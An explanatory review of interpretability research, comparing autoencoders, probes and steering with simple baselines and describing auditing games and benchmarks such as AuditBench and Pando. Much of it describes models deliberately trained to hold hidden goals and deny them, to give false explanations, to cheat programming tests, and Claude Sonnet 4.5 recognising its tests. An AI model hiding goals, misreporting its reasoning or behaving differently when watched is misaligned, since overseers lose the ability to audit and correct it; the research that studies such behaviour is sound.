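Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly beat a baseline when they could use the whole text instead of its last token. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such a result can arise. Their autoencoder probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets when both read just the last token. The figure rose to 19.6% when only the autoencoder probes could read every token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also read the whole text, by learning which tokens to pay attention to.

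The researchers also used autoencoders to find faults in datasets. One feature revealed that text written by ChatGPT was more likely to end with a full stop than text written by people, so a classifier could tell them apart by punctuation. Another picked out ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical. As before, the researchers later found both problems using an ordinary linear classifier. However, the autoencoder's grammar feature was considerably more accurate than the linear classifier on the mislabelled sentences.

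The team had wanted autoencoders to win, but in a post about the paper they wrote that promising results had "initially tricked" them several times, and that the improvements disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They did find autoencoders considerably easier to use for inspecting data, because public tools for browsing the features already existed. This convenience could matter to an engineer who is short of time, though none of the scores measured it.

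### Steering and AxBench

Engineers already had good tools for classifying text, so a new method would struggle to stand out. Autoencoders had become famous for changing a model's behaviour, as when researchers amplified a feature and the model talked constantly about the concept it represented. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of changing behaviour on two Gemma 2 models. It took 500 concepts from the published labels of autoencoder features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

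One of the simplest rivals was difference in means. The researchers took examples with the concept and examples without it, 144 in all, and subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first:

**w** = mean(**h** with the concept) − mean(**h** without it)

Adding **w** to the activations steers the model, and measuring how far an activation points along **w** detects the concept. In another competing method, a language model wrote a prompt instructing Gemma to include the concept. The scores below are averages. For detection, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and combine ratings for concept, instruction and fluency.

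| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
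| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples made detection much better, but only to about the level of a classifier that counts words, and it didn't improve steering. Linear probes were excellent detectors but nearly useless for steering, so a direction that detects a concept doesn't necessarily control it.

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the autoencoders' poor results on the published labels, which a language model had written and which often described particular words rather than broader ideas. Later work supports this explanation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, scored each feature by whether amplifying it promotes the expected words. Leaving out low-scoring features made steering more successful. As a control, the paper also tested leaving out features at random.

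In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their own questions. They looked for features that fired on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball". For several of the sites, the features they selected steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still not as well as prompting.

The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, because LoRA was scored on Wu's concepts rather than the new tags. Prompting also scored higher with the tags, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. But simpler tags probably don't explain all of the features' gain, because the features almost caught up with prompting on the rating for whether an answer included the concept.

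Jørgensen and Hansen thought prompting would be hard to match, since developers train models to follow prompts. They described steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less suitable for products but still useful for checking what a feature does. *AxBench* tests only tasks that a prompt can do. Researchers who steer a model to make it less aware that it is being tested, for example, can't simply ask it to ignore the test.

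### Finding differences between two models

After autoencoders lost these comparisons, the best remaining argument for them was that they find things nobody thought to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested one version of this claim. Model diffing means searching for differences in behaviour between two models, such as an old release and a new one. The paper's co-authors included Nanda and Conmy, who had both worked on DeepMind's experiment.

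The researchers gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. The baseline method has a language model describe how each pair of answers differs, then groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. The other method feeds the answers to a third model with an autoencoder and looks for features that fire more often on one model's answers. Both methods produce a list of hypotheses such as "the new model uses more tables".

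They tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Its frequency was the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared, and its accuracy was the share of those cases in which the behaviour was stronger in the predicted model. One model had learned to give risky financial advice, and the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts).

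On average the two methods were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses were about equally interesting, but they described some changes differently. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the language-model method reported more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more of the vertical bars and hyphens that produce them. The autoencoder method described an increase in mathematical notation more explicitly. Only the language-model method detected that the financial-advice model's answers had shrunk from an average of about 496 tokens to 68.

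Neither method found that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers. Kempf and colleagues thought access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Their autoencoder read only the text of the answers, so the experiment compares two black-box methods. It undermines the claim that people need autoencoders to find surprises in text, but doesn't test whether autoencoders can find surprises that don't appear there.

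### Marks and Nanda on what a defeat shows

Researchers on both sides accepted most of these numbers but disagreed about what to conclude from them. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued with Nanda on X about DeepMind's experiment and copied the exchange into the comments under the team's post. At least three conclusions were possible: autoencoders are poor tools, people need interpretability less than they thought, or the team had picked a task on which interpretability was never likely to help.

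Nanda thought the result counted against autoencoders. The early hope was that they would find unexpected concepts, represent them crisply, and eventually break a model down into a complete set of them. He thought a complete, crisp set of concepts should have done better at detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with a close second, but the gap was large enough to suggest to him that autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

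Marks replied that even a perfect autoencoder might have lost. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis isn't about autoencoders, and Marks had seen no strong reason to expect it to hold, though it might have been true. He was disappointed by what he considered bad judgement in choosing applications. Nanda agreed that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions. He added that detecting harmful intent was a task people cared about, and that this was only one of several failures that had changed his mind.

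Marks then distinguished two conclusions to draw when a simpler method matches autoencoders on a task where they had looked impressive. The earlier success is weaker evidence for autoencoders than people had thought, and fewer tasks need interpretability at all. Which conclusion matters more depends on the baseline. In a game where investigators had to find a model's hidden goal, searching the training data by meaning worked well. Marks took this almost entirely as a sign that interpretability was less necessary, because the search didn't involve the model's internals.

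By this reasoning, it matters whether a linear probe counts as interpretability. Marks said that it usually doesn't. Someone who uses a probe only to classify has learned nothing from the direction it found, so the probe should count as an ordinary machine-learning baseline. Using a probe to discover a fault in a dataset, as Kantamneni's team did, is arguably interpretability, so the credit still goes to an interpretability method, though a different one. On Marks's view, DeepMind's result was worse news for the field than Nanda's reading implied. Under Casper's looser definition, one interpretability tool had beaten another, and the better tool was useful and took little compute.

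Another participant suggested viewing autoencoders as a fancy way of sorting data into groups, which can suggest hypotheses without revealing a model's true concepts. Marks agreed and said he had never expected more. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague, approximate interpretability should be useful already. He acknowledged that people who had counted on a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had a lot to reconsider.

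Marks also answered Nanda's request for better tasks. He guessed that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value came from discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He thought most of the rest came from controlling what a model bases its answers on when no available data separates the wanted basis from the unwanted one. Suppose a company trains a model by rewarding answers that its staff judge correct. The resulting model might report what it believes, or it might report what the staff believe. As long as the staff are right, both kinds of model give the same answers, so no labelled example distinguishes them. An ordinary probe needs such examples, but a person who could read the model's features might be able to tell the two apart without them.

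One reader doubted that this problem would come up in practice, because interpretability takes a lot of work and a company could probably create the missing data with the same effort. That presumably depends on the case. Staff can write examples in which a false belief is popular, but can't easily write examples in which they themselves are wrong without knowing it.

Marks developed these ideas in two later posts. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues that solving a problem no one else can solve, even a toy problem, is evidence that an insight about a model is real. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* advises researchers to leave a problem to standard machine learning if people can readily detect it from a model's behaviour. Detecting harmful requests when thousands of labelled examples are available is close to the kind of task this advice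 rules out.

### Removing gender from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and his colleagues had already given an example of the kind of task he favoured. They introduced SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted influence from a classifier without labelled data that isolates that influence. They thanked Casper and Nanda, among others, for discussing the ideas behind the experiment.

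Researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every training example right by detecting gender alone. The test data contained equal numbers of men and women in each profession. On that data, the classifier identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time, and 24.4% of the time for the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession.

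To apply SHIFT, the researchers found the 67 autoencoder features that most affected the classifier's decisions. They looked at the text that activated each feature and judged whether the feature had anything to do with the job. They decided that 55 didn't, many because they concerned gender, and switched those off. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still off. They tried the same with individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

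*SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports a much simpler approach, which is to delete words such as "he", "her" and "Mrs" from the biographies and train the classifier on what remains.

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Deleting gendered words | 93.7% | 89.2% |
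| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The post also suggests why SHIFT worked. SHIFT seems to have been a more laborious way of deleting gendered words. Ten of the 55 features belonged to the model's first step, where it has done little more than look up each word. Switching off only those ten raised accuracy in the worst group to 72.3%, almost as high as switching off all 55, while switching off only the other 45 raised it to 58.5%.

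The comparison isn't perfectly even. The word-deletion classifier used activations from layer 1 of the model, while SHIFT's used layer 4. At layer 4, deleting words gave an accuracy of only 86.5%. An engineer with only the biased data would have had no direct way of knowing that layer 1 was better. Deleting words also requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT can reveal an influence that nobody had noticed.

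Marks called that last advantage minor and conceded the main point, that one can match SHIFT on this task with the same resources. He also argued against defending SHIFT on the grounds that deleting words will obviously fail on harder problems. If SHIFT succeeded here only because it amounted to deleting words, it might fail on those problems too. He thought the evidence that SHIFT would work more generally was very weak and that only further experiments could settle the question. This did not affect his argument that interpretability could solve this type of problem, but he was less confident that SHIFT would do so in practice.

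The post concludes only that this dataset was too easy to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Later experiments had used harder datasets with promising results, but still in fairly artificial settings. The post proposes using SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception, or to stop a reward model, which scores answers during training, from favouring flattery over correctness. Neither could be done by deleting a list of words. When the post appeared, its author knew of no research that had tried to separate concepts like these.

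## Auditing games: testing tools on models with planted behaviours

Marks wanted to try interpretability on problems that people can't solve from a model's behaviour or from labelled examples. Such problems are hard to find because researchers seldom know what is wrong with a model until some method has revealed it, but they can plant the problem themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a model organism to have a secret goal or bias and to deny having it, and a second group, which doesn't know the secret, investigates.

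An auditing game answers the charge of missing benchmarks, because the people who planted the behaviour know the right answer. It makes cherry-picking harder, because blinded investigators can't choose a task that suits their tool. Researchers can also compare a tool directly with a baseline by giving some investigators a sparse autoencoder and others only a chat window, then counting how often each group finds the planted behaviour. The charge about toy settings is harder to answer, because someone still designed the problem and may have made it easy in ways that nobody noticed.

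### The hidden-goal game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this type with human teams in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, even where the grading was mistaken, and to conceal this goal.

They planted the goal partly by training the model on invented documents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one such document, about a fictional Oxford study showing that reward models favour things people don't like, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. A model trained on enough of these documents learns what reward models supposedly favour, and may start doing it.

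Three of the four teams found the hidden goal, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools they used. This was a success for interpretability, but Marks acknowledged to Nanda that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Such a search finds passages about a topic even if they use different words, but it requires the training data, which an outside auditor usually won't have.

Four teams are too few to show which tool accounted for a team's success, and the game is hard to repeat. People who know the answer can't play again, auditors vary in skill, and there aren't many experts to recruit. In July 2025 Anthropic addressed this by having AI agents play instead. An agent can start from the same position hundreds of times, so researchers can add or remove a tool and measure the change in the agent's success rate.

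The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on its early hypotheses. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

If the runs were independent, at least one of four would succeed about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Pooling many runs should therefore have done better than 42%, unless the runs tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling step failed to select some correct answers.

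Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. But it had developed the agent on the same game it used for testing, so the result might not carry over to other models. It also conceded that planted behaviours might not resemble the ones real models acquire. And the agents failed in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent won't necessarily help a human auditor.

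### AuditBench

A test on one model with one hidden goal is a small sample. For AuditBench, released in February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different behaviours between them. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

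All 56 models in the main test are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The team made four for each behaviour by combining each of two methods for planting it with each of two methods for training the model to hide it.

To plant the behaviour, the team trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. It trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. At this stage, many of the models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked. The team used an automated interrogator to elicit these disclosures and another model to rewrite them as answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. It trained some models only to imitate the rewritten answers. It trained others to avoid the original disclosures as well, which made them better at concealing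 the behaviour.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could chat with the target in all 13 settings and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. A run succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each target model in each setting, for a total of 11,648. Each overall percentage below comes from 896 runs.

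| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the target | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's messages instead of the assistant's | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The tool supplies the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
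| Petri summaries | The agent reads summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds a direction that should make answers more honest | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that a separate AI model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and runs them all. Success depended heavily on this scaffolding. When the investigator wrote its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded 34.5–35.0% of the time, slightly less than with chat alone.

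The best tools were all black-box. The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two types of steering. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens treats a middle layer as the last one and shows which words the model would produce from there.

The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and hidden it by imitation. The tools made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on transcripts. On the models that had also learned to avoid their old confessions, the tools lowered the average success rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for transcript-trained ones.

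Scaffolded text completion, the winning black-box tool, owed much of its lead to the way the designers had planted the behaviours, so its win does not show that black-box tools are generally better at audits than white-box tools. It succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the transcript-trained half. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well reveal that behaviour when asked to continue a document.

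The hardest group was the transcript-trained models that had learned to avoid confessing. On these models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

The benchmark also allows a check on striking examples. One of the document-trained models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. With chat alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs. When it also had a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight runs, after seeing active features about AI governance and criticism of government and asking the model about AI policy.

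Taken alone, this case could overstate how useful autoencoders are for auditing. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs on the same model, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion succeeded in 15 each. Autoencoders also gave little benefit on any of the four groups of models as a whole. Casper found this kind of context missing from papers built on individual examples.

The internal tools didn't help with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14 of 16 for another.

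AuditBench's success rate doesn't measure false alarms. Every target has a planted behaviour, and an investigator who makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones gets full marks. A company deciding whether to release a model would care about the wrong guesses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included benign models in a smaller test of Anthropic's audit. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. This test was easier in another respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

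### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Some tools produced useful evidence but did not help the investigator succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They measured it by assessing each tool's outputs separately from the investigation. They gave a model a description of the planted behaviour and used it to classify whether each output pointed towards that behaviour.

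They found three reasons for the gap. The first was that the investigator didn't always use its tools. It made no calls to the unscaffolded text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the target's responses, it often supplied words that the target would probably have said anyway.

Other tools distracted the investigator. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as usual and missed behaviours it would normally have found by chatting. It identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with the summaries.

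The investigator also failed to turn good clues into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the secret, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. The investigator also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries correctly described how a model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

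A defender of interpretability could attribute these faults to a small model using an unfamiliar tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues agree that the gap may narrow as agents improve. But they also think the tools weren't ready. Their autoencoder and activation-oracle tools needed several stages of filtering before an agent could use the output, and they think more work on all the tools would probably raise the scores.

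Honesty steering, the worst of the six settings in the table, shows how much a tool's design can matter. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a replacement that derives the honesty direction from new examples and accounts for how far the activations already point that way. On AuditBench's document-trained models, the new tool found about 83–91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 35–39% for the original and 42–44% for an investigator without steering.

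That puts a white-box tool level with scaffolded text completion on the same type of model. These models were the easier half of the benchmark, so the result doesn't show that steering would work on the harder half. But it does show that AuditBench's low score for honesty steering applied to only one version of the tool, which is a reason not to treat any benchmark as a final judgement on a whole family of methods.

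### Pando and the problem of better questions

When an investigator with an autoencoder discovers that a model opposes regulation, the features may have revealed something that conversation couldn't, or they may just have led the investigator to ask about regulation, which a more thorough questioner would have done anyway. The second explanation looks likely in AuditBench's anti-regulation case, since two black-box tools did better than the autoencoder.

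Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. They give a limit on how much a tool can really add. Let X be a new input and Y the model's answer to it. The investigator already has some questions and answers, D, and the model's own explanation, V. A white-box tool then provides output W. If Acc\* is the best possible accuracy at predicting Y, then

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

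The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information that W gives about the answer beyond what the investigator already had. If W adds 0.005 nats (the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69), accuracy can rise by at most √0.0025, or five percentage points. If W adds no information, it doesn't help a perfect investigator, but it may still help an imperfect one.

To measure the real contribution, Zhong and colleagues needed models whose explanations they could control. In April 2026 they released 720 of them, all versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each makes yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. It sees ten named facts and decides with a hidden rule that uses between one and four of them. For each type of decision and number of facts, the team trained 20 models in each of three versions:

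- One version explains its real rule.
- Another has no training in explaining itself, and usually gives an empty or made-up reason.
- The third confidently gives a false rule, which uses none of the facts in the real one.

A model of the third type might break a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is high. Its stated reasons would be that the user was unauthorised, the request was complex and the user's trust score was low.

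An AI investigator received ten inputs, the model's decision on each and, in most settings, one extra source of information. It inferred a rule, and a second AI used that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 more inputs. The table gives the share of those predictions that were correct.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
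| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's own explanation was accurate, asking for it was the best method. When the explanation was missing or false, two white-box methods, gradients and relevance patching, helped by about 3 to 5 points. A gradient measures how much a small change in each part of the input would shift the model towards yes or no. Relevance patching, which researchers developed for finding circuits, refines the same idea. Autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

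Relevance patching helped more when evidence was scarce. With three example decisions instead of ten, it led by about 10 points. The accuracy figures also greatly understate how well it showed which facts the rule used, because the investigator could know that risk mattered and still guess the wrong cut-off, which would make many of its predictions wrong.

Zhong and colleagues investigated why some tools failed. For a set of the car-buying models, they measured what explained the variation in the importance each tool gave to different facts. Whether a fact was in the rule explained more than half of the variation for relevance patching, but only about 2% for the logit lens. Which fact it was explained 47% of the logit lens's variation. The logit lens showed that the model was processing, say, the car's colour, but the model had to do that whether or not the colour was in the rule.

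A simple baseline program, which didn't use a language model, considered many decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and combined their votes. It scored 77.1% for models with no explanation and 78.5% for those with false ones, close to relevance patching's 79.7% and 78.7%. The program had an advantage because it searched only decision trees, the correct form for the hidden rule. But its scores suggest that someone who can guess the general form of a hidden rule may not gain much from looking inside the model.

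Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods. It tested 78 variants for around $600 and raised accuracy by only one or two points over relevance patching. It didn't find any new source of information inside the models.

The team concedes that its models are small and its rules artificial, with every relevant fact clearly labelled in the input. It argues that this makes the failures more worrying, because methods that struggle under such favourable conditions are unlikely to do better on a real audit. This argument assumes that artificial models are always easier to interpret than natural ones.

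### The traces of narrow training

DeepMind's interpretability team warned that constructed models can have quirks that don't generalise. Minder, Dumas and colleagues demonstrated one such quirk in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). People usually plant a behaviour through brief extra training on a single subject, which makes that subject visible even when the model is processing something unrelated.

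The demonstration needs both the altered model and the original. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through both, recorded the activations for the first five tokens of each, and averaged the differences:

**δ** = mean(**h** after training − **h** before training)

They then translated **δ** into words, and also added it to the model's activations. One model's extra training had taught it false facts about baking cakes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist with **δ** added, it began to write about cake-baking methods. Another model had been trained only on lists of numbers chosen to make it like cats, and its **δ** translated into "cat" and "kitty".

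An AI investigator given information from the activations identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. With that information but no questions, it succeeded for 82%. An investigator without the information succeeded for only 39%, even when it could ask 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues presented this apparent win for a white-box method over a black-box baseline mainly as a warning. Broader training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no traces, so a tool that does well on narrowly trained models may be detecting how they were made. They suspected that the narrowly trained models were overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a constant bias towards cakes helps with all of them. When they removed the bias, most of the models they checked got worse at the planted material and better at ordinary text.

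They recommended mixing in unrelated text as a remedy. Adding one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones greatly reduced the traces, and with equal amounts the investigators could no longer reliably identify even the subject. But the models also tended to absorb the false facts less well, so the investigators may have struggled partly because there was less to find.

In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues controlled for that. They planted three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training so that all versions showed it about equally often. How easily tools could find the behaviour still varied widely, and the ranking of the methods by ease of detection changed from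 one behaviour to another.

Mixing in unrelated text no longer reliably hid the behaviour. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four. Working the behaviour into a stage of the model's normal training, instead of adding it afterwards, did more to hide it. So did having a fresh model of a different design learn from the altered model's answers. With activation oracles, investigators identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the models that learned from them.

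The models were tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters, and the behaviours were trivial. Even so, the result makes it hard to trust a tool's score on models made with only one recipe. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models from many recipes and reporting how strongly each model shows its behaviour. AuditBench had partly done this by using four recipes.

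### Damaged models

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) raised the possibility that planted behaviours can also be too hard to find, whereas critics usually worry that they are too easy. The paper argues that extra training often damages a model and that few people check for this. It reviewed 11 earlier projects, including AuditBench and the hidden-goal game. All had measured how often the model showed its planted behaviour, but far fewer had checked its general knowledge, the quality of its conversation, or whether its reasoning and activations still looked like those of a normal model.

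They then tested 80 of Pando's car-buying models, which had learned to answer only yes or no. Their conversation quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning scored 46.7% for naturalness, where 100% would mean a judge couldn't tell it from the original's. When the researchers retrained the models on the same hidden rules using pairs of better and worse answers, both measures largely recovered.

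The logit lens tended to improve most at recovering the rule in the models whose knowledge and conversation improved most. These changes in quality accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the lens's improvement. Across 19 of Szablewski's models, the logit lens also revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect).

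These findings weaken Zhong's argument that a tool which fails on Pando would also fail in reality, because some of the failures may have come from damage that a real model wouldn't have. The findings don't overturn Pando's ranking of the methods, and Wang, Bau and Wallace stress that they found correlations and didn't show that the damage caused the failures.

Their own set of models shows that making an organism more realistic can make an audit easier or harder, depending on the behaviour. They planted biases in models that answer medical questions, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. Models with a racial bias revealed more of it when they had kept more of their medical competence, while models with a gender bias revealed less of it when they conversed more like the original.

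They also disagree with Minder's advice. Mixing in general conversations made the models' reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added text. Instead they recommend training the behaviour in and then moving the weights part of the way back:

W = (1 − q) W(original) + q W(altered)

At q = 0.8, an example model showed its bias as often as before, and the other measures improved as q fell. The researchers acknowledge that their measures only approximate realism, and that people could learn to build models that score well on them but are still unrealistic in some other way.

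Sheshadri's team had itself found an accident of this type in AuditBench. Some of the models would finish an answer and then invent the user's reply. The team traced this to a bug in the training data for the models that had learned to avoid confessing. About 11% of the pairs in that data contained a user's message in place of the assistant's. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with an invented reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

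Researchers can know what they planted in a model without knowing everything that is in it. Sheshadri and colleagues concede this. They also concede that all their main results come from one base model, and that narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than those in which bad behaviour develops gradually.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested tools on behaviours that models already had. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, many from real users, and had an AI agent look for odd responses. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", although "max" didn't work as a maximum. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only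 one of 30.

Experiments like this provide a known answer without anyone planting it. The researchers showed a second agent the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. In some runs the agent could also consult activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders. All three had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, but here the agent did no better with any of them than by reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for both models and for investigators from three companies. Claude Fable 5 also searched overnight for better prompts and settings, but this made no difference.

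The tools sometimes changed the agent's conclusion, but the misleading cases offset the helpful ones. The tools usually showed both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting the two. For instance, a natural language autoencoder's output stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour. Zhong's team saw something similar with the logit lens, which showed what a model was representing but revealed little about what drove its decision.

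The test has its own limits. Nobody had trained these models to hide anything, so the conversation often contained good clues, and anyone with access to the model could try the change and see what happened. The agent could read activations but not alter them, which would have come close to running the experiment, so it couldn't use steering. It also lacked the gradient methods that had worked in Pando. The result is still awkward for activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, and two of the paper's four researchers had little reason to want it. Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles, and Subhash Kantamneni had helped to create natural language autoencoders.

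## Use on production models: what interpretability has added to real safety work

The strictest version of the uselessness charge holds that no interpretability tool has beaten ordinary methods on a problem somebody actually has, as opposed to a planted behaviour or a borrowed dataset. One good counterexample would refute this charge. Developers would have to have used a model's internals to learn or do something about a real problem, and been unable to do as well with a simpler method. It also matters whether the method was mechanistic, since a company can make good use of a model's activations without explaining any computation.

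Christopher Potts answered a milder version of the charge in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), the common complaint that interpretability hasn't improved any models. He thought critics had overlooked a good deal. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to, and used it to find a classifier that was among the best at the time. Research on how language models track word order led to the encoding schemes that helped make very long inputs possible.

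Potts conceded that interpretability still had no safety success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had linked the problem to a circuit or to particular activations. Potts thought that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risk should rely on adversarial testing for now and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

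Potts doesn't define interpretability consistently, counting informal analysis of attention when listing improvements but not counting the informal analysis that explained GPT-4o's flattery as a safety success. If the definition were broad throughout, the GPT-4o analysis would count as the missing safety success, whereas a narrow definition would shorten the list of improvements.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

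A better candidate appeared within two months. Developers often test a model by putting it in an invented scenario where it could misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in one set of 100 such scenarios, but more than 80% of the time it also remarked that it was being tested, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic therefore couldn't tell how much of the good behaviour would continue outside a test.

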